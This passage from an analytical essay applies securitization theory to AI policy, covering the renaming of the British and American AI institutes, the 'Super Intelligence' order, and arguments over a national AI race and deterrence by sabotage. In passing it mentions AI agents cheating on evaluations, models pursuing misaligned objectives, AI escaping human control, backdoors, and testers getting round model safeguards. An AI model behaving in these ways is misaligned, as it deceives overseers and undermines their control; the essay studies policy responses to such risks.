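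Parliament and the public can respond differently to the same security claim. In March 2003, British MPs voted by 412 to 149 for the government's motion on war in Iraq, a month after one of the largest protest marches in London's history. The government succeeded if the audience was parliament, but its success is much less clear if the audience was the public.

Léonard and Kaunert respond by dividing the audience into several, which a speaker has to persuade in different ways. Officials may want technical evidence, while voters may care more about whether the threat fits the national mood. *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, an article from the Israeli institute INSS, still treats the problem as unsolved. It cites a 2016 review by Balzacq, Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, which warned that researchers cannot easily compare explanations when the criteria for the audience are unspecified.

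Juha Vuori defends a reading closer to Wæver's. He concentrates on what speakers do when they call something a security matter, and how this can alter social and political relations, instead of trying to measure its causal effect on listeners. One advantage is that speakers remain responsible for their claims even when the audience is willing to accept them. But a researcher studying a particular case still needs to know whether the move succeeded. The most workable approach is probably to start with the security measure and ask whose consent it required. A new law requires the legislature's consent, but a secret programme may require only that of a handful of ministers, in which case a public speech about the threat is little evidence of whether the move succeeded.

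### Security without speeches

In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald argues that the framework is too narrow. It focuses on the speech of dominant actors, the moment when they intervene, and the naming of threats, so it can miss marginal speakers, slow change, and other ways people construct security.

Didier Bigo made a related objection in *Security and Immigration* (2002). He argued that much of what turns migrants into a security issue is the everyday work of police officers, border guards and intelligence services, and that no minister needs to announce an emergency. These professionals put migrants in the same databases as criminals, use the same technology on both, and compete for budgets by claiming expertise about danger. In *What's in an Act?* (2011), Jef Huysmans likewise drew attention to "little security nothings", the small devices and routines that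 spread surveillance without any decisive moment.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote that if a threat persists, the sense of urgency becomes part of institutions. Nobody makes a speech every year to explain why the country has an army, because earlier generations accepted the argument. This only partly answers Bigo, who argued that some routines never grew out of an accepted claim.

Accepting the objection completely would make every database check a securitization, and the word would no longer separate emergencies from administration. For AI, it is sensible to look at contracts, clearances and staffing as well as speeches, and to say which kind of evidence supports the conclusion. An institute may change more when it quietly begins to share staff with an intelligence agency than when its minister gives an alarming speech.

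### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

In *Securitisation and 'Riskification'* (2012), Olaf Corry argued that scholars had failed to distinguish people who point to an enemy and demand emergency action from people who point to conditions that might one day cause harm and recommend precautions. He called the second approach riskification and thought it described much climate policy better.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses a version of this distinction adapted from Rhinard and colleagues. The table below follows the one in that paper, with the power station added.

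| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people argue | Something will directly harm, and may destroy, what we value | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | We can measure and adjust this like other policy problems |
| What they want | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance between this and other goods |
| What the argument licenses | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions, including safety margins | Compromises and trade-offs |
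| The power station | B prepares to bomb it | B demands filters before anyone has proved how many people the smoke kills | B weighs the deaths against the cheap electricity it buys from A |

They applied these categories to 25 American texts on AI by government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They found both threat and risk language in government, and two texts that belonged to ordinary politics. They classed President Biden's 2023 executive order as mostly risk-based, because its drafters wrote far more about managing future harm than about adversaries. Yet the order's reporting duty rested on defence law. A text can therefore use the language of risk while its legal powers come from laws made to deal with threats, and an analyst who only counts words will miss this.

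Risk language is usually calmer and easier to reconcile with courts and parliaments. It can also last longer, because nobody can announce that a possible future harm has gone away, whereas a war ends, at least in principle. Precautions justified by risk may therefore become permanent without anyone having to defend them again.

### Cyber security and the authority of experts

Computer networks are the closest precedent for AI. Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum's *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009) examines what is distinctive about how people securitize networks, using the 2007 attacks on Estonia as its main case. After the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. Some commentators called the attacks the first cyber war, though nobody was killed.

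Hansen and Nissenbaum identified three patterns in talk about cyber security. The first, hypersecuritization, relies on a chain of disasters that has not yet happened, in which networks fail, then banks, the power supply and hospitals. The second brings in everyday life, for example by telling office workers that a careless click could help the enemy. The third, technification, presents the issue as one that only people with technical knowledge can understand.

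Technification is especially powerful when combined with securitization, because the issue then leaves ordinary politics for two reasons. Urgency leaves no time for public debate, and complexity makes the public seem unqualified to take part. Computer scientists gain an authority they would not have over, say, school funding. Because their work looks neutral, political choices about what to protect, and how much privacy to give up for it, can be mistaken for technical ones.

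Experts often deserve to be believed, and a legislature that ignored them would make worse decisions, but outsiders may be unable to check their claims. With AI, secrecy can make checking even harder. If only a state can run the most sensitive tests, as the British government argued in 2023, the public has to trust both the testers' skill and their account of results it cannot see.

### Five questions for an AI case

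E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, reduces the approach to "Security for whom? Security from what? And security by whom?" To tell a securitizing move from a completed securitization, an analyst must also ask what measure is proposed and whether it is accepted.

1. Who speaks? Name the person or body, and ask what authority they have and what they stand to gain. A technology minister, a company selling to the army and a scientist can all use the same sentence to different effect.
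2. What is to be protected? It might be a state, the public, a company's property or humanity. If the speaker begins with one and ends with another, the argument for the measure may have a gap in it.
3. From what? Look for an enemy, an accident or a condition that might cause harm later, and for a claim about survival. Without that claim, the case probably belongs under risk or ordinary politics.
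4. By which measure? Find out what the government or company actually did, and which normal rule it broke or bypassed. If there is no such rule, the speaker may have made a securitizing move, but on the demanding test nobody has completed a securitization.
5. Who accepted it? Identify the people whose consent the measure needed, and look for evidence that they gave it because of the alleged threat. A legislature may pass the same bill to create jobs.

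## Renaming the institutes: is a new name a securitizing move?

Peter Kyle announced the AI Security Institute's new name to defence ministers, generals and diplomats at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute in a written statement on 3 June. Both appealed to national security, but only the British institute's new name includes the word "security".

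### From Paris to Munich

Kyle spoke three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. The French hosts had given more time to investment, jobs and the public benefits of AI than the British had in 2023. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security.

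US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned against heavy regulation and said his administration would keep American AI free of ideological bias. He also cautioned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. He dismissed "safety" but kept an argument about hostile powers, and Lutnick took much the same position in June.

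Vance was in Munich on the same day as Kyle and accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing free speech. Kyle told the conference that the institute's scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech". He said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. His remark about free speech could also be read as a message to Washington, but the evidence for that is only circumstantial.

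### What Kyle announced

The opening of *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* is mostly about economic growth. Kyle presented security as a condition of growth, because businesses would use AI only if they trusted it. He then turned to crimes that had already happened, such as a theft of $25 million by fraudsters who imitated bank officials on a live video call. He added that the institute had found that AI models reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that testers had got round the safeguards of every model they tried.

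Kyle described all this as a risk to "our people, their way of life, and the sovereignty and stability" that supports it. This is close to the Copenhagen School's language of existential threat. The practical changes were more modest:

- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crimes.
- The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess whether models could help with science that has military uses.
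- It would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers published the weights. Kyle said the government could not discuss these results publicly but would share them with allies.
- It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, and said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance.

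In the UK government's press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament headed "AI Security Institute", Kyle said the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". There is a good deal of truth in this, since the institute's 2023 list included weapons and hacking. But that list also included biased outputs and discrimination, which the institute dropped with the renaming, and the criminal misuse team was new. AI ethics researchers objected to the omission of bias and discrimination.

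Kyle's treatment of loss of control varied with his audience. In Munich he said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". Officials left the subject out of the press release. In the letter and the written statement, Kyle put it more mildly, telling MPs that risks might come from the models themselves, that nobody yet knew their full extent, and that the government could not ignore them. Journalists who read only the press release would reasonably have concluded that the institute now dealt with criminals and hostile states and had stopped working on misalignment.

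### What Lutnick announced

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. Officials chose a name for the center that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards". He gave no example of the abuse. He was probably referring to the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump had already revoked. The 2024 Republican platform had attacked that order for imposing "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology, according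 to The National.

Wæver might have recognised Lutnick's complaint, since he also worried that officials use the word "security" to get powers they could not otherwise justify. But Wæver's remedy was to return issues to ordinary political debate, while Lutnick kept the security tests and directed most of the suspicion abroad. CAISI was to compare American AI with that of adversaries, track the use of foreign systems, and look in adversaries' systems for malign influence and backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave.

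Lutnick also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can demonstrate today that a model helps people find flaws in software. It is much harder to demonstrate in advance that some future model will escape human control, or that competition between companies will make all of them careless. A focus on demonstrable risks therefore tends to favour work on misuse, and Lutnick mentioned neither loss of control nor structural risk. But the words "such as" left the staff some room to cover other risks, and they have done so. CAISI's 2026 request for information on AI agents covered models that pursue misaligned objectives without any attacker, and the center has since written about agents that cheat on evaluations.

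One of CAISI's tasks was unrelated to danger. Lutnick wanted it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The same officials would therefore both assess the risks of American AI and promote it abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, a trade press report from that week, described the center's primary role as "more or less the same". Carvao (2025), writing a month later, saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. On the center's functions, the evidence favours FedScoop. For example, NIST had set up a taskforce on national security testing, with staff from across the government, before Lutnick renamed the institute.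 By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

Carvao has a better case on the center's purposes. In slides from March, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas. Two of these, deploying American AI securely and keeping it safe from adversaries, are about protection. The other three are adoption at home, conditions abroad that favour American AI, and strategic competition with China. Carvao's contrast leaves security out of both sides, which fairly reflects the American name.

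### The five questions applied to both texts

| | Kyle, February 2025 | Lutnick, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks? | The minister in charge of the institute, to a defence audience. He wants growth and public trust in AI. | The cabinet secretary in charge of the institute, mainly to American industry. He wants faster innovation and American dominance of standards. |
| What is to be protected? | The British people, their way of life and the country's sovereignty, and also economic growth. | US national security, and American companies' freedom to innovate. |
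| From what? | Hostile states, criminals, people seeking weapons, and AI systems that escape control. | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, adversaries' AI systems, and also censorship and regulation. |
| By which measure? | A new name, a criminal misuse team, closer work with defence and the Home Office, and tests that cannot block a release. | A new name, voluntary agreements and tests, assessments of foreign AI, and opposition to foreign regulation. |
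| Who accepted it? | Kyle needed nobody's vote, and told Parliament ten days afterwards. | Lutnick needed no vote in Congress, and companies choose whether to take part. |

Kyle comes closer to a securitizing move than Lutnick does. Kyle named an existential threat, at least in outline, and had the authority of office. Lutnick named adversaries but did not claim that the country's survival was at stake, and he wanted fewer restrictions on American companies. One could call part of his statement a desecuritization, because he wanted to stop officials from using national security as a reason to regulate companies at home, though he treated foreign AI as a security threat.

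The last row of the table is the least informative, because neither man asked anyone for anything. Ministers can rename a research body inside their own department without persuading a parliament or the public, so we can infer very little from MPs' silence about whether they agreed that AI threatened British sovereignty.

### A security claim without an exceptional measure

After naming a threat to sovereignty, Kyle assured companies that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". If a health minister said that a drug threatened the nation's survival and then promised not to keep it off the market, people would wonder whether he believed the warning. Kyle could reply that he did not yet know which models were dangerous, and that testing was how he would find out.

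Kyle never claimed the special right that, for Wæver, defines a security claim, and he gave up the most obvious power it could have brought him, the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. He came closest with the phrase "at all costs", which, taken literally, means that no other goal could outweigh the one he was describing. But he used the phrase about loss of control, for which he announced no new measure, while the criminal misuse team was a response to much more ordinary dangers.

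The secrecy about test results is the best candidate for an exceptional measure under the demanding test from the 1998 book, but it is a weak one, because governments routinely keep some security research confidential and the institute continues to publish. According to a New York Times report in The Indian Express, the institute's findings on Anthropic's Mythos model came out six days after the company announced the model. The same report says the institute keeps much of its research private.

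Floyd's test, which requires only a change in behaviour justified by the threat, gives a different answer. The criminal misuse team passes, and so does CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, which came less than four months after Lutnick's statement. On this test, both renamings led to small but successful securitizations. But almost any government response to a serious crime would pass too.

Olaf Corry's idea of riskification describes Kyle's programme better than any of these tests. Kyle wanted scientists to study dangers whose extent was unknown, and to help companies reduce them before anything went badly wrong. This is precaution, which doesn't require an emergency. The fairest description of the Munich speech is that Kyle used the language of threat to introduce a risk-based programme, making a securitizing move in words without trying to complete it.

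Someone who follows Didier Bigo might reply that security professionals can take over an issue through staffing and routine, so the speech is the wrong place to look. Some evidence supports this. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in 2026, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and some of the institute's roughly 100 staff came from the intelligence agencies. But the director of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023. If security professionals were gradually taking over, they had started well before the renaming, so the new name is poor evidence of when the takeover happened.

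### Later names: "safety" goes, "security" rarely replaces it

Most other bodies have not followed the British example, which suggests that governments have not simply moved from safety to security. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) to cooperate on AI safety. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported that the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

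The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's change of name to its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator. By then the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names and replaced it with different words. All the members could agree that they did "measurement".

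NIST's consortium of companies, universities and other organisations dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026, when the AI Safety Institute Consortium became the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said it would now concentrate on innovation and adoption. Yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists "bias and limitations of generative tools" among the consortium's six task groups, next to chemical and biological security. The American body, with neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, thus planned to work on bias, which Kyle had excluded from the British institute's work. This was still only a plan, as NIST had published no records of the consortium's earlier meetings or achievements and expected its activities to resume in earnest only in August.

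Next, on 29 September 2026, Trump changed the name of the technology itself, signing an order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The White House lists the order as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* has the full text. The order covers correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, but agencies need not alter old regulations or contracts. It gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so even a spam filter that counted as AI would count as SI. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

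Among researchers and AI companies, "superintelligence" had a narrower meaning. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to be 'SpaceXSI'* explains it as a hypothetical system that outperforms humans in essentially every kind of thinking, which some safety advocates fear could escape control and cause human extinction. A president who used the word in that sense would be making a very alarming claim. Trump instead complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, and the drafters of the order wrote about promise, creativity and "limitless opportunities" without naming a threat.

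The order is better understood as marketing. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes it as part of an effort to change how the public sees AI. The Hindustan Times article cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. It's not clear that the new label will help. In another poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep the old term.

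CAISI soon got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) already used it on 12 October, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) used it at the end of the month. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, including "demonstrable risks" and "adversary" systems. The only edits change "AI" to "SI" and replace references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff".

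The Pentagon followed on 13 November. *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that quotes the Pentagon's own release, states that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Department of War Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not include the word "security", although the military had the best claim to it.

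### Names compared with money and legal powers

A name is easy to change, so budgets and legal powers are better evidence of what a government wants from an institute. The New York Times reports that the AI Security Institute has £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, while its American counterpart was to receive about $10 million in 2026. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the British one evidently covers several years. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, compares annual budgets and puts CAISSI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies British spending of roughly $80 million a year.

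The difference is still large, considering that most of the leading AI companies are American, but it has little to do with the word "security". Ministers promised the British institute's predecessor £100 million in 2023, before either name existed, and the American institute was already small under Biden. The British institute spends most of its money on staff, whom it can pay up to £145,000 a year, a good salary for government but low for an AI company.

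Neither institute has gained legal powers from its new name. Lutnick's list gives CAISI voluntary agreements with developers, and companies voluntarily let the British institute test their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British institute cannot compel companies to share models without new legislation. Its researchers also get no information on how companies train their leading models, which limits what they can learn from testing the finished models.

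This dependence became a practical problem in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. A minister who believed that unexamined models threatened national sovereignty would presumably want a law against such withholding, but Britain still had none more than 18 months after the Munich speech. Perhaps ministers judged that compelling the companies would lose their goodwill, which is a respectable reason but an odd one if they believed national survival was at stake.

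The United States once had a stronger power, the reporting duty under Biden's order, which rested on a law written for national defence. That duty is closer to an exceptional measure than anything in Kyle's speech or Lutnick's statement, and it dates from when officials still spoke of safety.

Kyle did the opposite with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, by keeping its name and trying to change its work. In July 2025 he wrote to its chair that defence and national security should be at the core of its activities, that its leadership should reflect this, and that the government could review its longer-term funding the following year. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation that September. The institute is a charity, so Kyle could not simply give it orders, but it relies heavily on public money. Its researchers in health and the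 environment had more to fear from his letter than the AI Security Institute's staff had from the Munich speech.

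## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Kyle wanted to protect the British people and Lutnick wanted to protect American national security, but many scientists have described advanced AI as a danger to every country. Governments have a reason to restrain AI together if AI itself is the threat, but each has a reason to hurry if the threat is that a rival will get it first.

### Macrosecuritization

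Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, used "macrosecuritization" for security claims made on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. They thought it was harder to get an audience to accept such claims than national ones. States easily come to see each other as threats, but humanity has no parliament or army, so a speaker who wants to save it has trouble finding an audience with the power to act, and in practice has to persuade the great powers.

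A successful macrosecuritization also draws smaller conflicts in underneath it. During the Cold War, a government with a local rebellion on its hands could present the rebels as agents of world communism and get weapons and money from Washington. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, sets out four kinds of universal claim that speakers make:

- An inclusive claim defends a way of life that is supposedly best for everyone, as Marxists and Christian missionaries have done.
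- An exclusive claim gives one group superior rights over the rest of humanity, as the Nazis did.
- An existing-order claim defends institutions that all states share, such as sovereignty.
- A physical-threat claim concerns dangers to humanity or the planet, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

The claim that AI could cause human extinction is a physical-threat claim. Calls for the "free world" to win the AI race are closer to an inclusive claim. They appeal to everyone's interests but support measures taken by one state and its allies, so they can be hard to tell apart from national securitization.

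Vuori also points out that most countries have laws for a national emergency, while a declared global emergency rarely gives anyone new powers. A claim made on behalf of humanity often seems to have no author, which can hide whose interests it serves. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States persuaded allies, competitors and even some enemies to join a global war on terror, which also displayed American dominance. *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) raised a similar suspicion about attempts to make human survival a security goal.

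### AI as the threat, or China as the threat

The best-known claim on behalf of humanity is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories, who included prominent AI scientists and the heads of several leading AI companies, wrote that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. They named an existential threat and a referent object but proposed no measure, so nobody can tell whether an audience has accepted one.

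Chinese and Western scientists issued longer statements at meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. In the Beijing statement, they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and said that research combined with "a prudent international governance regime" could reduce most of them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the extinction statement as threat-based and the dialogues as risk-based, because the scientists at the dialogues called for governance rather than emergency powers.

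Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for protecting the nation in "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay of June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI and founded an investment firm specialising in AI, so he had both inside knowledge and a financial interest. He expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years, which would lead to superintelligence. He wrote that this was "a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He predicted that the US government would take over the work in a secret programme he called "The Project".

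In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). Days earlier, presidents Biden and Xi had met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials thus agreed with China on a shared danger from AI in the same month that the commission called for a race against China.

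### What 25 American texts contain

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells measured how often American speakers use each framing. They selected 25 texts that explicitly dealt with AI as a matter of national security, technological risk or emerging threats, taking the press articles from CNN and the New York Times. They marked passages with 30 codes, labels such as "regulation" or "adversary". They drew the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

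"Security" was the most common of the listed codes, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575, "regulation" 457 and "adversary" 255. "Catastrophic" appeared 41 times alongside "control" and never alongside "militarization", while "adversary" appeared 18 times alongside "militarization" and only once alongside "regulation". In these texts, at least, catastrophe and military rivalry were almost separate subjects.

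The paper mainly compares President Biden's 2023 executive order with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. The paper dates the report to 2019.

| Share of all codings in the document | Executive order | Commission report |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| "Regulation" | 20.32% | 3.34% |

Each document uses its favoured code more than six times as heavily as the other does. The commissioners also mentioned China 696 times. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report went further than either document, with "militarization" making up 43.7% of its codings.

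Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast mainly to each body's job, since people appointed to think about national security tend to see adversaries. They also consider whether the president matters, because most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence inconclusive. The question would be hard to settle from two documents, because the order and the report differ in author, date, president and type. An executive order tells agencies what to do, so it will naturally mention regulation a lot. The researchers also chose texts that were already about security or risk, so their counts cannot show how common the security framing was in American writing on AI overall.

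The texts they name date from 2019 to 2024, before Trump's second term and both renamings. If the president matters, threat language should have increased afterwards. Lutnick's 2025 statement fits this only partly, because he was wary of adversaries' AI but wanted fewer security controls on American companies.

### The argument for a national project

Aschenbrenner and the commissioners did not set out their case as a formal argument, but a case for a government race to superintelligence needs something like these premises:

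1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over all others.
2. China is close enough to get there first.
3. A Chinese victory would be worse than the dangers of hurrying.
4. Private companies cannot win, or keep the technology safe from theft, without state direction.
5. No agreement to slow down would hold.

Aschenbrenner thought the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because a superintelligent system might find and disable an enemy's missiles and submarines. One objection is that the lead might not last long enough to use, since rivals often copy a technology within months or a few years. Gideon Futerman, a critic of Aschenbrenner who writes on existential risk, objects that even if the advantage would be decisive, pursuing it would be dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project was about to cancel their nuclear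 deterrent, they would have a strong reason to attack it first, and the more decisive they expected the advantage to be, the stronger that reason would be.

Governments have previously misjudged how close a race was. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had opened a "missile gap", when the United States was ahead. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after it was clear that there would not be one. CAISI's 2025 evaluation, in which American models beat DeepSeek's on almost every measure, suggests that China was behind at the time. That does not refute Aschenbrenner, who mostly worried that Chinese spies would copy the weights of a critical model at the last moment. But the risk of theft supports better security at American companies much more than it supports a faster race.

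Whether a Chinese victory would be worse than the dangers of hurrying depends on how hard it is to control a superintelligent system. Aschenbrenner was fairly optimistic. He wanted the United States to have a lead of one or two years so that it could spend perhaps six months of that lead on research into preventing misalignment. Six months will not reassure anyone who thinks solving the problem could take decades, or that nobody knows how long it would take. Futerman adds that leaders who have told their country that its survival depends on the lead will find it politically very hard to use any of it for safety research, because they would have to desecuritize the race just when winning seemed most important.

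The premise about companies is probably the strongest of the five, at least on theft. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that no AI company then met the third of RAND's five security levels, so none could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone a state. He agrees that companies may need help from intelligence agencies. However, a government can set security rules and share intelligence without running the research. A secret national project would also give a small group of officials control over a uniquely powerful technology, and the scientists most worried about safety might lose their influence, as several did after the atomic bomb.

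Aschenbrenner gave the least attention to the possibility of an agreement. He dismissed proposals to pause as "clearly not the way", then cited the race with China as a further reason not to pause. This is circular if the only evidence for the race is that nobody will agree to stop. Belfield argues that an agreement might be enforceable because frontier training needs enormous data centres and specialised chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore deny chips to countries that refused inspections. He also suggests that America and its allies develop frontier AI together, which he thinks would be safer and less adversarial than national projects. He accepts that his scheme would be weaker if developers learned to train powerful models with much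 less computing power or across scattered sites.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Futerman turned the objection about decisive advantage into a general argument in "The Manhattan Trap", published around the start of 2025. They accept that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. These assumptions would motivate a race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make it self-defeating, because racing would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of whoever controlled the AI undermining democracy at home.

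They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma usually associated with an arms race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both sides like joint restraint best, but neither wants to be the only one holding back.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to a government, winning the race alone is worth 3 (because it might bring war or a loss of control), a race between both is worth 2, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back:

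- holding back is worth 4*p* on average;
- racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2.

Holding back is better when *p* is greater than 2/3. Inspections and reliable intelligence matter because they can raise a government's confidence past that point. Now suppose the government expects no war and no loss of control, so winning alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p*, the value of holding back, for every possible *p*. Inspections can no longer help, because the government would rather race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped.

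Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is about whether winning alone is better or worse than joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that winning alone is worse if both their assumptions hold. The weak point is the assumption that governments understand the situation, since leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face. A president who thinks loss of control is science fiction will see a prisoner's dilemma and race, even if he is in a trust dilemma. In that case, scientists' warnings could do more to encourage restraint than an inspection system.

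### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a third approach in "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AI because they did not expect China to do nothing while the United States built a weapon that could dominate it.

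In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers were already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply and ultimately bomb its data centres. This threat would make each state reluctant to try. They wanted governments to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on what would trigger an attack and by building large data centres away from cities. They also proposed measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen American industry.

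The proposal takes state rivalry for granted and tries to use it to produce restraint. This is an advantage because it does not require Washington and Beijing to trust each other. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, because nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while here a state would have to strike first, based on intelligence about a training run that might look much like an ordinary commercial one. It could bomb a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one spread over several hidden sites. Sabotage that delayed a project by only a few months might also convince the victim that it had to hurry.

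Nuclear deterrence is not an entirely reassuring precedent. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats reliance on nuclear weapons as likely to end in catastrophe in the long run. It presents the atomic bomb as an example of how states adopt a dangerous technology and then cannot give it up. A deterrence system built around AI might have the same problem, even if it kept the peace for decades.

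### Sears on why great powers fail to act

Nathan Sears tried to explain the nuclear failure and others like it in his University of Toronto doctoral thesis, "Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure" (2023). He presented the argument at a conference in Montreal that March and died in a fire the next day, according to the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

He examined ten attempts to get states to treat something as a threat to all of humanity:

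- on weapons, the international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the prohibition of nuclear weapons;
- on the environment, the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss;
- artificial intelligence.

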